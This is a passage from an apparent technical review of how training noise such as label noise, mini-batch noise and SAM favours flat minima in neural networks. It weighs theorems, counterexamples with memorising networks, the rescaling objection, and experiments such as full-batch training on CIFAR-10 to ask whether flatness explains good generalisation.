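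The slow drift could still happen within the length of a pretraining run. In the two-weight network, Adam's 2/η² steps become 2(w/η)² steps if both weights have size w. For w = 0.02 and the learning rate of 0.0006 that Vyas and colleagues used for GPT-2-small, this is about 2,200 steps, fewer than in their run. But a toy model cannot show that the drift occurs in a transformer. To test this directly, one could train language models with different batch sizes for the same number of steps, switch them all to the same large batch until their losses match, and then compare the curvature of the loss and the rank of the weights.

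## Do the weights that noise selects generalise better?

For some artificial tasks, where theorists choose the rule that generates the labels, they can prove that the solutions noise favours do well on new data. For real tasks, the evidence comes from correlations across trained networks and from experiments that add, remove or replace the noise.

### Why flat minima might generalise

The best-known argument for flat minima, made by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997, is that they need fewer bits to describe. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) explains that one can store the weights of a flat minimum with lower precision and lose no performance.

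Rounding the weights by δ in a direction of curvature h raises the loss by ½hδ². For a fixed tolerance, the largest acceptable δ is proportional to 1/√h, so the number of bits needed in that direction is a constant plus ½log₂h. Curvature 100 times lower saves about 3.3 bits.

Short descriptions help a classifier generalise because there are few of them, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the training data by luck. Suppose a classifier gets all n training examples right and takes b bits to describe in a code chosen before the data were seen. With 95 per cent confidence, its error rate on new data is then at most (b ln 2 + 3)/n, which is 1.2 per cent for 1,000 bits and 60,000 examples.

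But the number of bits depends on the sum of the logarithms of the curvatures, while label noise lowers the sum of the curvatures themselves. A minimiser with curvatures 3 and 0.01 needs about 2.5 fewer bits than one with curvatures 1 and 1, although its curvatures have a larger sum.

Another argument uses a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which depends on how the training loss changes when Gaussian noise of variance s² is added to every weight. The loss rises by about (s²/2) tr H, and the bound adds a term that grows with ‖w‖²/(2s²n), where ‖w‖ is the distance of the weights from a reference point chosen in advance. At a flat minimum s can be larger, which shrinks this term, but large weights can cancel the advantage. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, point out that sharpness-based bounds for general networks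 typically include such extra terms, so these bounds do not show that flatness alone is enough for good generalisation.

Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest fits generalise well for one simple network, which has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons without biases. The inputs are lists of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. If the number of training examples, n, is at least on the order of d log d, all of the network's flattest fits have a squared error on new data of at most d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Training in the lazy regime needs on the order of d² examples for the same task.

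The proof works because a neuron without a bias responds to a sizeable share of the inputs, whichever way its weights point. Each such neuron therefore adds to the sharpness at least in proportion to the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. Low sharpness limits the sum of these products, which in turn limits how complicated the function can be.

In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) study a broader class of targets called *multi-index models*, whose labels depend on only a few directions of a Gaussian input. Their networks have one hidden layer without biases and an activation such as ReLU or the square. They first consider bad fits, whose hidden weights are nearly perpendicular to those directions. For ReLU, these fits are sharper than the theoretical minimum by a factor of order √n, or about 100 for n = 10,000 examples.

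Their second result is that the flattest fits generalise under stricter conditions. The target must be a sum of functions that each depend on one direction of the input, and a network of the same type must be able to approximate it very closely. The errors in the stored labels must also be very small. With 1,000 examples and 2,000 neurons, their standard deviation must be below about 0.0007 for labels of order 1, ignoring constants.

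### Learning a weak signal

Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR*, compare training with and without label noise. Each input has two patches of d numbers. One is a fixed signal μ multiplied by the true label, which is 1 or −1. The other is Gaussian noise perpendicular to μ, with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The network applies the same hidden neurons to both patches, squares their positive responses and sums the squares using fixed output weights.

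The theorem covers signals so weak that ‖μ‖/(σ√d) is at most of order 1/√n, with d at least of order n². Full-batch gradient descent can then bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, but the trained network still misclassifies at least 24 per cent of new inputs. If each label flips with a small probability at every step, the training loss stays well above zero, but the error on new inputs falls to at most 2exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. Both results hold with high probability.

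The flips may help because of how the two patches affect this network's sharpness. The network can produce the same output from the signal patch or the random patch, and either one adds sharpness in proportion to its squared length. In the paper's main simulation, the squared length is about 500 for the random patch and 4 for the signal patch (‖μ‖²), so the flattest fits use the signal. If the signal patch were longer than the random patch, the flattest fits would memorise the random patches instead.

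By this argument, the slow drift from label noise replaces memorisation with the signal, and this takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η². The theorem gives a time proportional to 1/η, which looks too short when η is small.

The simulation used 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and a flip probability of 0.1. Without label flips, the training loss fell nearly to zero and test accuracy was poor. With them, the training loss hovered around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily. The result supports the predicted direction, but the simulation lies outside the theorem's conditions, since n² is 40,000. The error bound is informative there only if C exceeds about 14. Huang and colleagues also trained VGG-16 on part of CIFAR-10 and added noise to the fine detail of the images. The advantage of label noise grew as the image noise got stronger.

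A theorem about a known target can establish that noise causes better predictions, and why, as the results on sparse targets do. But the conclusion depends on whether the target suits the bias. In the earlier example with inputs (1, 2) and target 2, label noise moves the coefficients from (0, 1) to (2, 0), which is a flatter solution but the wrong one if the true rule uses only the second input.

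### The rescaling objection

In 2017, Dinh and colleagues objected that a network's sharpness can change without any change in the function it computes. Take one training input, (1, 1, 1), with label 1, and suppose the true rule is to output the first number if it is positive. A good network has one ReLU neuron that reads only the first number, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. A bad network adds two neurons that read the second and third numbers, with outgoing weights of 1 and −1. The outputs of these two neurons cancel on the training input but not on most new inputs.

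A neuron with incoming weight c and outgoing weight a adds c² + 3a² to the sharpness here. Multiplying c by 10 and dividing a by 10 doesn't change the network's output.

| Network | Sharpness with all weights of size 1 | Sharpness with c = 10 and a = 0.1 | Lowest sharpness from rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 4 | 100.03 | 3.46 |
| Bad | 12 | 300.09 | 10.39 |

The rescaled good network is about eight times as sharp as the original bad one, yet it still computes the right function. Choosing the network with the lower raw sharpness would therefore select the bad one.

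This objection applies to sharpness as a measurement, but not to the solutions an algorithm reaches. Rescaling a neuron moves the weights along the set of minimisers. The slow drift along this set stops only once each neuron has its flattest scaling, so rescaling cannot explain a difference in sharpness between two networks that have stopped drifting. The relevant comparison in the table is between 3.46 and 10.39.

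Vardhan and colleagues similarly argue that rescaling can make any good fit as sharp as we like, but cannot make their class of bad fits nearly as flat as the flattest fit. This answers the claim that rescaling makes sharpness meaningless, but it doesn't rule out that some of the flattest networks are bad for other reasons.

### Flattest networks that only memorise

Wen and colleagues found such networks by changing the architecture slightly. They kept the task of multiplying the first two inputs and compared four networks with one hidden layer. They trained the networks with a version of *SAM*, an optimiser introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020). SAM moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. Their version takes the uphill step for one example at a time and, like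 label noise, favours a low trace when its steps are small.

| Network | Do all the flattest fits generalise? | Did the network trained with SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU without biases | Yes, with enough examples | Yes |
| ReLU with simplified batch normalisation | Yes, for specially structured training sets | Yes |
| ReLU with biases | No | No |
| ReLU with biases and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

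The failures come from networks that memorise. The inputs are corners of a hypercube, so a hyperplane can separate any one of them from all the others. A ReLU neuron with a bias can therefore be active on only one training example. A network with one such neuron per example fits every label and outputs zero for all other inputs.

This memorising network is as flat as any fit can be. Let x′ be the input x with an extra 1 for the bias. If a ReLU network with one hidden layer outputs y, the squared sensitivity of that output is at least 2‖x′‖|y|. A single responding neuron reaches this bound if its scaling is right. With 30 dimensions, the lowest possible sharpness is 2√31, or about 11.1. Both the memorising network and a four-neuron network that computes the correct rule everywhere attain it. The two are equally sharp, although with 100 training examples the memorising network is wrong on all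 but 100 of about a billion possible inputs.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment with biases, SAM found a much flatter network than gradient descent with weight decay did, but its predictions on new inputs were much worse and began to deteriorate after 4,000 epochs. With layer normalisation, SAM reached a network that generalised almost perfectly. Equally flat networks that memorise the training data also exist, so something other than low sharpness must have determined which network SAM reached. Wen and colleagues did not test label noise, which might lead to a different network among those that are equally flat.

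The memorising network in this counterexample also exists for d Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, because these inputs are always corners of their convex hull. Vardhan and colleagues state that they are not all corners, and argue that the counterexample depends on discrete data. The network does not need biases either, because d Gaussian inputs are linearly independent, so a neuron without a bias can respond to any one of them and to none of the others.

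The proof by Vardhan and colleagues does not rule out these networks because, as they acknowledge, its estimates hold for one network at a time and not for all the flattest networks at once. This gap is serious because the network that training produces depends on the data. Their result therefore does not establish that every flattest fit generalises when there are only as many examples as dimensions. Wen and colleagues' result for networks without biases avoids the problem by requiring more examples than dimensions.

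Flat minima can generalise poorly even when the loss is convex. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, count a minimum as flat only if the training loss is exactly zero throughout a ball around it. They prove that such a minimum can have a large loss on new data while a sharp minimum of the same problem generalises optimally.

A simplified problem shows how a flat minimum can generalise worse than a sharp one. Each example is a list of 10,000 random bits zₖ, and the loss is half the sum of zₖ max(wₖ, 0)². With ten training examples, about ten of the weights have a bit of 0 in every example. If one of these weights is 1 and all the others are −1, the training loss is zero and stays zero when the weights move by any distance below 1. On new data, the bit for the positive weight is 1 half the time, so the expected loss is ¼. This minimum is flat only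 because that bit is never 1 in the training set. Setting all weights to zero gives no loss on any data, but this minimum is sharp by the strict definition, because small moves in many directions raise the training loss.

Schliserman and colleagues also prove that algorithms can reach such solutions. A version of gradient descent that uses the highest-loss point within a fixed distance converges to a flat minimum, but its loss on new data can stay large. SAM, which approximates this method, can even converge to a sharp minimum that generalises poorly. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD generalise optimally on the same class of problems. These proofs use worst-case examples, so they show that flat minima do not always generalise well, but not how often they fail in practice.

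### Correlations across trained networks

In trained networks, flatness often correlates with accuracy. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a large comparison from 2019, in which sharpness measures were the best predictors of generalisation among more than 40 candidates. Such a correlation can help to choose between similar networks, but it cannot establish that flatness causes the better predictions, because a setting such as the learning rate can affect both.

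The correlation also depends on which networks are in the sample. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) examined mostly transformers and found that sharpness did not correlate well with generalisation. Sharpness correlated instead with training settings such as the learning rate, which improved generalisation in some set-ups and worsened it in others. In several cases, sharper networks had lower error on data from a different distribution than the training data.

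Later experiments showed the same reversal in image classifiers. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares several architectures trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. The regularised networks were often sharper but made better predictions. Rescaling the layers does not explain this, because two of the three sharpness measures are designed to be unaffected by it. Flatness still went with a smaller gap between training and test performance among the networks without regularisation, but not among those trained with both augmentation and SAM.

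Fan and colleagues changed the amount of data instead. They trained networks on different fractions of the 60,000 MNIST digits, then measured how far each network's weights could move in 500 random directions before its loss on the same small subset of digits exceeded 0.1. The weights of networks trained on more data could not move as far, so these networks were sharper on the small subset, yet they classified new digits far better.

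When Fan and colleagues held the data set fixed and varied the batch size, minima with larger volumes were more accurate. Among the networks that noise selects from one data set, flatter ones may well be better, even though training on more data would produce a better network that is sharper on the original examples.

### Experiments that change the noise

An experiment that changes only the noise can show that noise caused a difference. Label noise raised accuracy in the CIFAR-10 escape experiment and the pruning study, for example, but lower sharpness may not have been the reason.

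Crediting flatness for such gains can be misleading. In *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) trained classifiers with SAM and SGD on CIFAR-10, with fixed errors in 30 per cent of the labels. SAM's best test accuracy was 17 per cent higher than SGD's. With both methods, accuracy peaked in the middle of training, long before the loss converged, so the flatness of the final minimum could not explain the gain.

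Baek and colleagues then split SAM's update into two parts, the size of the prediction error and the sensitivity of the outputs to the weights. Applying SAM's uphill step only to the error brought little benefit, while applying it only to the sensitivity kept nearly all of the gain. In a two-layer linear network, the sensitivity-only version acts approximately like a penalty on the output weights and on the activity of the hidden layer. Adding a similar penalty to SGD in deep networks recovered a substantial part of SAM's advantage. An algorithm designed to find flat minima can therefore help by changing the path of training.

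*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examines an approximate flatness measure that other researchers had used as a training penalty to test whether flatness causes generalisation. Adding the same vector to the output weights of every class changes this measure but leaves all predicted probabilities unchanged. Shifting the weights so that one reference class has zero weights gives, on average, twice the value obtained by centring the weights of all classes around zero. Two networks with identical predictions can therefore make different predictions after a training step on the penalty, so the experiment tests this particular penalty rather than flatness as a property of the function.

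### Can an explicit penalty replace the noise?

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried to match SGD's generalisation without mini-batch noise. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, randomly shifting and mirroring the images in every run in the table. SGD used batches of 128 images, while the full-batch runs computed each step from all 50,000.

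| Training method | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch with SGD's settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch with longer training and a new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with an explicit penalty and twice the learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| The same with the penalty computed on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

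Gradient clipping shortens any step whose gradient is too large. Clipping and longer training together closed about 18 percentage points of the 20-point gap between the first two rows. Most of the gap therefore came from steps that were too few and too unstable, not from the lack of a preference for flat minima. It is easy to confuse these two causes when comparing large and small batches after the same number of epochs.

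The explicit penalty closed the rest of the gap. Geiping and colleagues divided the images into fixed blocks, treated each block as a mini-batch, and replaced the ordinary loss with the entropic loss. This removed the random sampling but kept its predicted average effect.

The result shows that mini-batch noise can be replaced, but its effect still matters, since full-batch training without the penalty stayed almost two points behind SGD. Doubling the learning rate without the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75 per cent, so the higher rate alone does not explain the improvement. Adding the same penalty to SGD hardly changed its accuracy (95.81 per cent), as one would expect if SGD's noise already supplied most of the benefit.

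The random shifts and mirror images were still a source of noise, so Geiping and colleagues removed them too. With a fixed set of ten altered versions of each image, full-batch training reached 95.11 per cent and SGD 95.20 per cent. On the original images alone, full-batch training reached 89.17 per cent. SGD reached 84.32 per cent with its default settings and 90.07 per cent with double the learning rate.

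These runs used ordinary learning rates and did not test label noise. The corresponding experiment for label noise at a small learning rate would keep the expected loss fixed, remove the random changes to the labels and add the curvature penalty (ησ²/4B) tr H to the loss. If accuracy stayed the same, the penalty would be enough to explain the benefit. If accuracy fell, some other effect of the noise would have to explain the difference.
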